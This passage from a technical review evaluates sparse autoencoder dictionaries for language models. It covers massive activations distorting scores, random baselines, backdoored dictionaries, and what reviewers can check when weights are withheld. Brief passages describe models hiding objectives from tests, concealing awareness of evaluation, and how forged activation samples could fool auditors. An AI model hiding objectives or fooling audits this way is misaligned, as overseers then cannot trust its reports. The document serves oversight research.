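| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
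| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen dictionaries look 180 times better than the Gemma ones by FVU, the usual score, but they are worse outside PC1 and increase the model's loss more. The plain loss increase is therefore a useful check on FVU. Loss recovered is less useful here because its baseline zeroes the activations, which removes PC1 too. Fixing PC1 at its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so a dictionary can probably get much of its loss-recovered score just by reconstructing PC1.

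PC1 still belongs in the score because the model needs it, but a reader needs both numbers. The gap between them also depends on the length of the test passages, because first tokens make up a larger fraction of shorter passages. For one published Pythia 160M dictionary, PC1's share fell from 88% with 128-token passages to 33% with 2,049-token passages, and the error outside PC1 fell from 8.1 times the total to 1.5 times. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on texts of at most 128 tokens, so their most striking ratios may be larger than a reviewer would find on long documents.

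### Important features that fail to recur

Massive activations also distort the choice of which features to inspect. A natural way to choose is to start with the features that raise the model's loss most when set to zero in the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way and looked for the top 50 in dictionaries trained with other random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if any decoder direction in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule that also compared encoders.

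In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Results were similar in four other models, so a developer that published a list of the features its model "relies on most" might be listing features that another training run would not reproduce.

Delisle and Tan explain this by noting that a dictionary can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (10, 0, 0). One training run may learn a feature that points along PC1. Another may learn the pair (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0) and give each an activation of 10, so that the sideways parts cancel. The pair (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) works equally well, but its features have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of the first pair, so they wouldn't count as matches. If a researcher sets one feature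 of a pair to zero, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, which leaves a large error. The feature set to zero then looks important even if its sideways direction has no meaning.

TopK doesn't favor one feature along PC1 over a pair, as long as the total number of active features stays within 64. A penalty on the sum of the activations favors the single feature, because the sum is 10 for the single feature and 20 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or content error. In another test, they removed only the sideways part of each important feature, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

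However, the penalty did not remove the features that point partly along PC1. In GPT-2, their number rose from about 65 to 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Different runs mostly used the same ones. Recurrence across seeds is therefore evidence that training settles on the same solution, but a reviewer still has to test whether the model uses those features.

The problem also varies by model and layer. In both Gemma 2 models, around 90% of the top 50 recurred without correction, which is reassuring because much of the outside testing used Gemma 2. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred.

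### The proposed correction

Delisle and Tan propose keeping PC1 away from the SAE, a method they call bypass. They subtract the average activation, remove the PC1 component, and train the SAE on the remainder. When they put the reconstruction into the model, they add the exact PC1 component and the average back:

x̂ = x̄ + SAE(remainder) + (v · (x − x̄)) v

where v is PC1's direction, with length 1. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average ones, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from between 4% and 40% to between 73% and 99.5%. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. The loss increase in Qwen fell by 44%. Most of the improvement in Qwen probably comes from freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had been pointing partly along PC1.

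Bypass also improved crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained across several layers, like those in Gemma Scope 2. In crosscoders for Pythia 1.4B, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

A reviewer can apply a simpler correction to someone else's published dictionary. She estimates the first principal component (PC1) from a sample of activations, drops every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, and ranks the rest. This removed 0.7% to 4% of the live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The correction changes only the ranking, so the reconstruction stays the same.

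Neither correction makes a dictionary as a whole much more reproducible. With bypass, 44% to 68% of all features recurred, about the same as before. Classifiers built on 20 features also gained less than one percentage point in average accuracy on any model. The bypassed component, like the linear path of a skip transcoder, appears in no feature, so researchers have to study it separately.

### Published dictionaries, measured again

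Delisle and Tan then measured 44 published dictionaries on Wikipedia text, in passages of 128 tokens.

| Suite | Dictionaries tested | FVU | Error outside PC1 relative to FVU (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 12–29% | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B only | 12 | 5–26% | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama Scope | 6 | 32–42% | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 2 | 15–18% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

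These ratios are far below the 892 they found for their own Qwen SAEs, mainly because of how developers prepare activations. DeepMind and the Llama Scope team leave out special tokens, where many of the massive activations occur. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowers PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length before encoding. Without this, the ratio for one of its dictionaries would be 10.9.

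Outside PC1, Gemma Scope 2 and Gemma Scope have nearly the same range of FVU, at 11–36% and 13–39%. Gemma Scope 2's lower overall FVU is therefore weak evidence that its dictionaries are better. The similar ranges don't show that they are no better, because the two suites are for different models and have different L0.

Comparisons between dictionaries for the same layer are safer because the ratio depends almost entirely on w1, a property of the activations. The ratio was therefore nearly the same for every dictionary at a given layer and left their order unchanged. The choice of test text can change the score as much as excluding PC1 does. Neuronpedia lists an FVU of 25% on The Pile for the layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionary with an L0 of about 82. On Delisle and Tan's text, the same dictionary scored 21%, and 26% outside PC1.

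Qwen-Scope's developers removed extremely large activations before training. According to Delisle and Tan, the developers did not state the threshold, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores exactly. Delisle and Tan tested six Qwen-Scope dictionaries for the base version of Qwen3 8B. With every token included, the two layer-7 dictionaries had an FVU above 100%, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. Removing the largest 0.8% of activations lowered their FVUs to 24% and 21%.

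At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median activation length removed the same tokens, so the choice made no difference. At layer 30, a dictionary with 50 active features had an FVU of 28% with a cutoff of 10 times the median and 7% with a cutoff of 20 times. The higher cutoff kept the long activations, which are easy to reconstruct and add a lot of variance. The error outside PC1 was about 30% either way. The release doesn't report the cutoff, so someone could make the score at this layer look better by raising it.

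### Random baselines

Even a corrected FVU doesn't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with dictionaries that can't learn freely. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps random feature directions throughout training, and only the encoder and biases learn.
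- A frozen encoder keeps random detectors, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen version, each feature direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the ordinary SAE should score clearly better. The table gives averages over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160. The last two columns give scores on two SAEBench tests, sparse probing (where guessing would score 0.5) and RAVEL.

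| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Label scores also differed little between the trained SAE (90%) and the soft-frozen one (88%). With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 70%. These figures suggest that a clear label with a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary learned anything in training.

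The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The researchers partly addressed this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681. The encoder was still trained without constraint, so even this dictionary was far from random as a whole.

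A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while plain TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

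This artificial test may be harder than the real problem, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs in the table had one for every 14. But the result still matters to a reviewer looking for a rare concept such as bioweapons, because the reconstruction scores didn't show that the rare features were missing.

The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A separate audit supports that reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. For concept detection with one feature, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between trained and random dictionaries, 0.72 against 0.69, is smaller than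 that, so the test may be too noisy to detect a real advantage.

A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004 and might separate the dictionaries better. Chanin also found that scores on the two SAEBench tests that delete features from classifiers can fall as training continues, and advises against using them. Plain reconstruction error distinguished between SAEs more clearly and steadily than any of the tests, and it most consistently separated trained SAEs from the frozen baselines. Developers should therefore keep reporting it, with the part outside PC1 shown separately.

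### From average loss to working programs

A small rise in average loss can seriously damage a long answer. Suppose a program has 50 tokens at which any mistake would break it. If the model has a 0.5% chance of a mistake at each one, the program works 78% of the time. If the reconstruction raises that chance to 2.5%, the program works only 28% of the time, although the average loss on those tokens has risen by just 0.02.

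Programming exercises can measure this damage directly, because anyone can run the resulting code. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) uses the HumanEval exercises to test chat models with and without a dictionary's reconstruction in place. The reconstruction replaces activations only from the last token of the prompt onwards. The prompt's first token, where massive activations are common, keeps its original activations, so this setup may damage the model less than replacing every activation would.

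If Llama Scope's dictionaries lower the chat model's pass rate, part of the drop may be because they were trained on the base model.

Good quality scores don't rule out tampering either. Ahlers and colleagues found that a maliciously altered dictionary can change a model's behaviour while several standard scores stay close to normal.

### Scores that a release should report

These findings suggest a fuller set of scores than most releases provide.

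| What to report | Details that a reader needs |
|---|---|
| FVU, in total and outside PC1 | PC1's share of the variance, and whether the activations were rescaled |
| Tokens left out | The exact length threshold, the special tokens excluded, and the length of the passages |
| Loss increase | The model's normal loss, the text, and which positions the reconstruction replaced |
| Performance on a practical task | The model's results with and without the dictionary, and whether it is the base or the chat version |
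| Random baselines | The same scores for dictionaries with frozen parts, trained on the same data |
| Recurrence across seeds | Separate figures for the whole dictionary and for the features the developer highlights |
| Noise in each benchmark | The spread over several runs of the test on the same dictionary |
| Identity of the file | A cryptographic hash, so that users can confirm they have the developer's version |

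Recurrence needs its own random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. In some low-compute runs, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

Most of these additions take little compute compared with training a large suite. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations, and anyone with the dictionary and stored activations can calculate both parts of the FVU. The random baselines take more compute because someone has to train them. Each SAE in the Sanity Checks study took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

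## Released dictionary, withheld weights: what can be checked

Suppose a developer releases the complete dictionary for a model but withholds the model's weights. Anyone can download the encoder, the decoder and their settings, but outsiders can only send the model text and read its replies. A reviewer therefore has the exact formula for every feature but can't get the activations needed to compute it.

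As of December 2026, no developer appears to have released a dictionary for a closed language model. The known dictionaries for closed models are for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Anthropic and OpenAI published only displays of their features. All five suites that He and colleagues compared in June 2026 are for open-weight models. Neuronpedia's catalogue also lists dictionaries for open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss. Neither list is complete, so a small release may have gone unnoticed.

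The closest real cases involve embedding models, which output the vector that the dictionary describes. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through its API. They published the dictionaries and the vectors.

### Five levels of disclosure

Between a few displays and the full weights, a developer has several options. In the list below, each level includes everything above it.

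- Dashboards show passages on which a feature fires, usually with a label and a density.
- The dictionary consists of the encoder, the decoder and their settings, as files.
- Sample activations are stored vectors from the model, together with the texts they came from.
- For readings on chosen text, the reviewer submits her own text, and the developer runs the model and returns the features' activations.
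- With the weights, the reviewer can run and change the model herself.

| Check | Dashboards | Dictionary | Sample activations | Readings on chosen text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting features | Only if every feature has a page | Yes | Yes, including how many fire in the sample | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing features and finding near-duplicates | By reading example texts | By direction | By direction and by when they fire | By direction and by when they fire | Yes |
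| L0 | By adding up the listed densities | Still only by adding up the listed densities | On the sample | On her own texts too, if the developer returns every feature | Yes |
| FVU | No | No | On the sample | On the sample only | Yes |
| Loss increase | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Testing a label on new text | No | No | Only on texts in the sample | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | No | No | No | No | Yes |

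A reader can calculate L0, the average number of features active per token, by adding up the densities on the dashboards. If a dictionary has three features that fire on 50%, 20% and 10% of tokens, its L0 is 0.8, whether or not they fire together. This requires a dashboard page for every feature, and the densities are the developer's own figures. The reader can therefore check whether the densities are consistent with the L0 the developer reports, but can't confirm that either is correct.

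A reviewer can't compute the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for a chosen text from the readings alone. The reviewer can use the public decoder to turn the readings into the reconstruction x̂, but computing FVU also requires the original activation x, which the developer has kept.

Measuring the loss increase and steering the model both require overwriting an activation and running the rest of the model from there. A developer could run either test at a reviewer's request, but the reviewer would have to trust the reported result.

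Neuronpedia has dashboards for Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the open-weight model Qwen3.5 27B, but it hasn't enabled live inference for that model. Visitors can read the stored passages but can't test a sentence of their own there, though anyone with enough hardware can download the model and do so. By contrast, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, December 2024) announced access to that model and its features through Goodfire's API, so users didn't need to run a 70-billion-parameter model themselves. A company could offer the same service for a closed model.

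### Why querying the model cannot fill the gap

A reviewer who has only the dictionary cannot tell whether it fits the closed model, however many times she queries the model, because a model's outputs do not determine its activations.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that anyone with a transformer's weights can rotate its internal coordinates without changing any output. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Multiplying by R and then by its transpose Rᵀ changes nothing, since RᵀR is the identity matrix. The rotated copy of the model comes from four replacements:

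1. Replace each token's embedding e with Re, so that the residual stream starts out rotated.
2. Each attention or MLP block reads the stream through a matrix W_in. Replace it with W_in Rᵀ. On the rotated stream, the block then computes W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, exactly as before.
3. Each block writes its result back through a matrix W_out. Replace it with R W_out, and rotate any bias added there too. The block now adds a rotated version of its old output.
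4. Replace the final matrix W_head, which produces the logits, with W_head Rᵀ. This undoes the rotation.

The normalisation steps between the blocks don't interfere with the rotation. RMSNorm, a common kind, divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. Many models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, but *QuaRot* (2024) explains that one can first move these scales into the neighbouring matrices.

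LayerNorm, another kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this step singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore convert LayerNorm models to an equivalent RMSNorm form before rotating them.

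If the original model's activation is x, the copy's is Rx at every layer and on every text. The two models give the same replies, apart from rounding errors.

A model with two-dimensional activations shows what this does to a dictionary. In this example, which ignores normalisation, a prompt produces the activation (3, 0). The final matrix has the row (1, 0) for the token "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", so the logits are 3 and 0, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of about 95%. The dictionary has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a ReLU encoder with the same two rows, and no biases. The encoder's dot products are 3 and 0, so the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), a perfect reconstruction.

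Rotating the model by half a turn changes the activation to (−3, 0) and the rows of the final matrix to (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The logits are still 3 and 0, so the probability of "yes" is unchanged. But the encoder's dot products are now −3 and 0. ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so neither feature fires, and the decoder returns (0, 0) instead of (−3, 0).

A quarter-turn is worse in one respect, because it moves the activation to (0, 3), which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly with the other feature. If the first feature were labeled "lying" and the second "coffee", the coffee feature would activate whenever the model lied, and the FVU would be 0. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would almost never carry one feature onto another, so the reconstruction would more likely fail badly.

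More informative outputs wouldn't help. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves that nobody could recover even the final matrix exactly from an idealised service that returns the exact logit of every token, because a rotated copy of the matrix would give the same outputs. The proof also covers models with LayerNorm, because a vast number of rotations keep LayerNorm's special direction in place.

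Khilar (2026) states more generally in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that no statistic of the logits can distinguish the rotated copies. Specifying a rotation takes h(h − 1)/2 numbers, where h is the model's width (the number of entries in each activation). At a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million numbers about which the outputs provide no information.

Queries also miss internal changes other than rotation. In a toy model, Khilar added two neurons to an MLP block with identical inputs and opposite outputs. They cancelled out, so the block grew from 32 to 34 neurons without changing any output. In the same model, the inputs to the block used only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in its first matrix could change without affecting the output. A reviewer can't learn from a model's replies how many neurons it has, let alone whether a transcoder's features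 match them.

Engineers also rotate models in practice. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate models to find dimensions they can delete. On Llama 2 70B, they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the original's performance on the tasks they tested. "QuaRot" uses rotation to remove unusually large entries so that a model can run with 4-bit numbers. A company might serve a rotated copy of its model for ordinary engineering reasons. Customers would not notice the rotation, but a dictionary trained on the original model would fail on the copy unless someone rotated the dictionary too.

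### What a dictionary shows on its own

The rotation argument means only that the model's replies can't confirm that a dictionary fits. It gives no reason to suspect that a particular dictionary is false. Publishing one is still quite useful, mainly because it commits the developer to a precise claim.

Suppose a company says that feature 40,112 detects deception. Publishing the encoder specifies exactly which activations count as a detection. If the company lowered the feature's threshold after a failure, outsiders could tell, because the new file would have a different cryptographic hash. If a regulator, a court's expert or the public later gets the weights, they can test the feature that the company originally described. If the company had released only dashboards, they would first have to get the dictionary from the company and trust that it was the same one.

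Outsiders can also read the model's width from the files, because it equals the number of entries in each feature direction. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi had to guess this number for Claude 3 Sonnet. With the dictionary, he could have read off the width and the number of features per dimension. *Qwen-Scope* lists this ratio for every release. It is 16 for the dictionaries of ordinary models and 16 or 64 for those of the mixture-of-experts models.

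A suite with a dictionary for every layer also reveals the number of layers, and the two numbers together give a rough size for a standard model:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For Qwen3 8B, with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 7.2 billion parameters. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 48 layers and a width of 2,048, it gives only 2.4 billion, because it doesn't count the many small MLP blocks. A developer that wants to keep its model's size secret therefore has a reason not to publish dictionaries, but how much they reveal depends on the model's design.

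Width is also one of the few things a reviewer might be able to check against the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues used queries to work out that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, so a dictionary with directions of another length could not have belonged to those models. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make such measurements harder. Even if a reviewer could measure the width, a match would be weak evidence because many models have the same width.

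Outsiders can also check the release for internal contradictions. Two features whose directions have a cosine of 0.99 are close to duplicates, and a dictionary full of such pairs has fewer distinct features than its size suggests. A dictionary with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, which a computer can compare in minutes. Near-duplicates should also promote almost the same next tokens, because a token's score is the dot product of the feature's direction with that token's row in the final matrix. If the dashboards show quite different tokens for two such features, the dashboards and the files probably don't belong together.

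It's also possible to find features that can never fire, provided the developer rescales every activation to the same length before encoding. Gao and colleagues rescaled theirs to length 1. If a feature's encoder row is w and its total bias is b, then for any activation x of length 1

w · x + b ≤ ‖w‖ + b

Suppose activations are scaled to length 1, and a feature has an encoder row of length 1, a bias of −0.3 and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8. Its pre-activation can't exceed 0.7, so the feature would stay off whatever the model did. A developer couldn't use its inactivity as evidence of honesty, and a dashboard that showed it firing at 1.4 would be wrong. The test misses features that can fire but never do. With a threshold of 0.65, for example, the feature fires only when an activation is within about 18 degrees of its encoder row, and the model may never produce one.

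Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can reveal more about what a feature contains. Peng and colleagues express feature directions from small dictionaries as sums of directions from a dictionary with 131,072 features. In a dictionary with 2,048 features, one feature for words starting with "ab" had the direction

0.85 × ("ab" direction) + 0.36 × ("a" direction)

So the narrow feature had taken over part of the general one. The general "a" feature in the same dictionary fired on all "ah" words but only 24% of "ab" words. Measuring those rates required activations, but a reviewer could have seen the overlap in direction from the decoders alone. For a deception feature, she can list the narrower features whose directions partly overlap with it and ask the developer to report on those too.

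Two features can have matching directions and still behave differently. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries for Google's gemini-embedding-2, 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. The figure was 59.7% when they compared the features' firing patterns instead. The two figures were closer for their other model, Nemotron, at 69.4% and 66.4%. A reviewer who has only the decoders may overestimate how stable the features are.

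A crude fake would probably fail some of these checks. If a developer filled the decoder with random directions, the cosines between them would cluster around zero, without the groups of related features that training produces. But a dictionary properly trained on a different model would pass every check. The checks use only lengths and dot products, which stay the same when the entire dictionary is rotated, so they can't show whether the dictionary fits the model behind the API.

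### What sample activations add

A reviewer who has stored activations can run the encoder on them and see which features fire. She can also calculate L0 and FVU, count the features that never fire in the sample, and train a linear probe for comparison.

A reasonable sample of activations is small enough to publish. Delisle and Tan used up to 100,000 activations to score each released dictionary. At a width of 4,096 and 16-bit precision, that many would take up about 0.8 gigabytes. A sample of this size is plenty for an average over the whole dictionary, but a feature that fires on 0.003% of tokens would fire only about three times. To test a rare feature, the developer has to include texts that ought to activate it.

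Satellite data are an example of how informative such a sample can be. Google publishes the vectors from its AlphaEarth Foundations model, which summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained dictionaries on these vectors, along with a version whose feature directions stayed random.

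They then tested how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature could pick out. In the trained dictionaries, 88% of features matched at most one group, and most matched none. A typical entry of the original vector matched 12. Features in the dictionary with random directions looked as specific as the trained ones, so a reviewer who judged only specificity could not have told the dictionaries apart. But the random dictionary left eight times as much variance unexplained. In the Sanity Checks study on Gemma 2 2B, a frozen random decoder left about three times as much. Measuring unexplained variance on a sample of activations can therefore identify a random decoder whose features look fine on dashboards.

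Outsiders can't tell from the sample which model it came from. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which Benson and colleagues cite, found that dictionaries for models with random weights got about the same label scores as dictionaries for trained models. Good label scores on a sample therefore don't prove that the activations came from the advertised model, or even from a trained one.

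A dishonest developer could invent the sample outright. It could choose a few features for each token, run the decoder, and add some noise:

x = W_dec f + b_dec + noise

If the noise made up 20% of the variance, the FVU would be about 20%, and the developer could change the score by changing the amount of noise. For the toy dictionary above, the developer could invent activations that are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. The reviewer would calculate the FVU correctly but learn nothing about the model.

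Honest mistakes and favourable choices are more likely than forgery. The activations might come from the base model when customers use the chat version, or from a checkpoint the developer has since replaced. The developer might also have left out languages on which the dictionary does badly. Qwen-Scope's selection rule, for example, is incomplete because it gives no cutoff for large activations. A useful sample therefore includes the full texts, the position of each token, the layer, the exact model version, any rescaling, and the rule for leaving tokens out.

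Some checks can catch carelessly forged activations. In an ordinary chat model, an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. If two texts in the sample begin with the same sentence, their activations should agree on that sentence, apart from rounding errors. If the sample comes from the very end of the model, the reviewer can also compare it with the model's public outputs. The logits are a linear function of the last normalised activation, so she can fit that function on some of the sample and test it on the rest. But this second check needs more detailed outputs than many services provide, and developers usually train dictionaries on earlier layers, where the link to the logits is much less direct.

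O'Neill and colleagues computed their vectors from the abstracts of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science papers. These vectors are easier to trust because anyone can send the same abstract to OpenAI and compare the result. The rotation problem doesn't arise either, because a rotated vector wouldn't match OpenAI's output.

They could also test labels without the weights. GPT-4o labeled each feature from the five abstracts that activated it most, and a smaller model then used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on other abstracts. The median correlation between these predictions and the actual results was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the dictionary, and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. A reviewer could repeat this test on newer abstracts. For a closed chat model, the developer or someone else with access to its systems would have to produce the new activations.

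### One claim at every level

Suppose a company says that feature 40,112 in the dictionary for its closed chat model detects when the model deceives a user, and that the feature never fired in 5,000 test conversations. The company also reports an L0 of 60 and an FVU of 25% for the dictionary. The company and all the figures in this example are invented.

The reviewer sees on the dashboards that the feature's strongest examples all concern lies, mostly in novels and news reports. None comes from a conversation with an AI. The listed density is 0.01%. If the test conversations averaged 800 tokens, they contained 4 million tokens, and the feature should have fired about 400 times. She asks the company why it reports no activations. The company replies that it counted only those above half of the feature's maximum, a threshold its announcement had not mentioned.

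When the company publishes the dictionary, she records the file's hash and confirms that the feature can fire above that level. She finds no near-duplicates of the feature, but the directions of 14 others have a cosine similarity above 0.3 with its direction. According to the dashboards, one of the 14 responds to fake invoices. It may fire in place of the general feature on some inputs, so she asks the company to report all 15 features. She still has no evidence that the dictionary fits the company's model.

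The company then releases a sample that includes activations from 100 replies in which the model lied and 100 similar replies in which it told the truth. On this sample, L0 is 58 and FVU is 24%, close to the company's figures. At the company's cutoff, feature 40,112 fires in 62 of the lies and 3 of the honest replies. She also trains a linear probe on half the examples, and it detects 47 of the 50 lies in the other half, so the activations contain information that this one feature doesn't capture.

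She can now estimate how strong the clean test result is as evidence against lying. If the feature misses 38% of lies, and the misses are independent, the chance that it would miss all of k lies is 0.38^k, which is 38% for one lie and 0.8% for five. The result is therefore good evidence against frequent lying in the tests but weak evidence against a single lie. However, the misses may not be independent. If the feature mostly misses lies about money, for example, it could miss any number of them.

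To find out, she asks the company for readings on text she has written. In 40 conversations, she leads the model to put false charges on an invoice. Feature 40,112 fires in 4 of them, and the fake-invoice feature fires in 31 of the other 36. This supports the suspicion she formed from the decoder. She also submits 40 honest texts containing words such as "lie" and "trick", and feature 40,112 fires on 9 of them. The company runs the model each time, so she depends on it to use the right version and report every reading.

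Once she has the weights, she first checks that the model gives the same replies as the one customers use. She then repeats the readings and gets the same results. On text she chose herself, FVU is 29%, somewhat worse than on the company's sample, and the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.12. Next, she sets feature 40,112 to zero while the model writes the invoices. The model still adds false charges in 38 of 40 cases, as it does when she removes a random direction of the same size. The feature may be a fair indicator of some lies, but she has found no sign that the model needs it to lie about invoices.

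Finally, she gets the 5,000 test conversations from the company and runs the model on them, recording all 15 features. Feature 40,112 stays below the cutoff throughout, as the company said. The fake-invoice feature fires in 11 conversations, so she reads those replies and compares the charges with what the users had ordered.

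## Late 2026: access that could stand in for the weights

Developers of closed models study their models' activations with internal tools and usually publish those tools only for open-weight models. Anthropic, for example, used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) came with training code and trained NLAs for popular open models, but not the NLAs for Claude.

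An NLA describes an activation in sentences instead of as a list of features. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activation and writes a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions pointed to cases where Claude thought it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

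The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so a partly invented one can score well if it helps the second model rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announced a Neuronpedia page where outsiders can investigate this on several open models, but they can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6. This tool would also be harder for Anthropic to publish than a dictionary, because both halves began as copies of Opus 4.6 and releasing them would mean releasing modified versions of the model.

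Access to activations is becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who sees only text could therefore miss more than with earlier models.

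### The case for withholding weights, and the reply

Developers have good reasons to keep weights private. Training is expensive, and a competitor with the weights could offer the same model without paying to train it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) cites the cost of training and the value of the intellectual property. A developer also can't recall weights after publishing them. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't monitor that copy or shut it down. Even sharing weights privately puts them on more machines that a thief could steal them from. Anthropic makes a similar case about safety information in general in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

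These are strong reasons against publishing weights, but weaker ones against letting a few reviewers study a model on the developer's own machines. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits need more than the ability to query a model. With access to its internals, auditors can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks.

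*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies a similar argument to regulation. Several laws and guidelines call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. But a model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same replies as a model without one, so passing the tests can't establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access such evidence requires and the access reviewers get.

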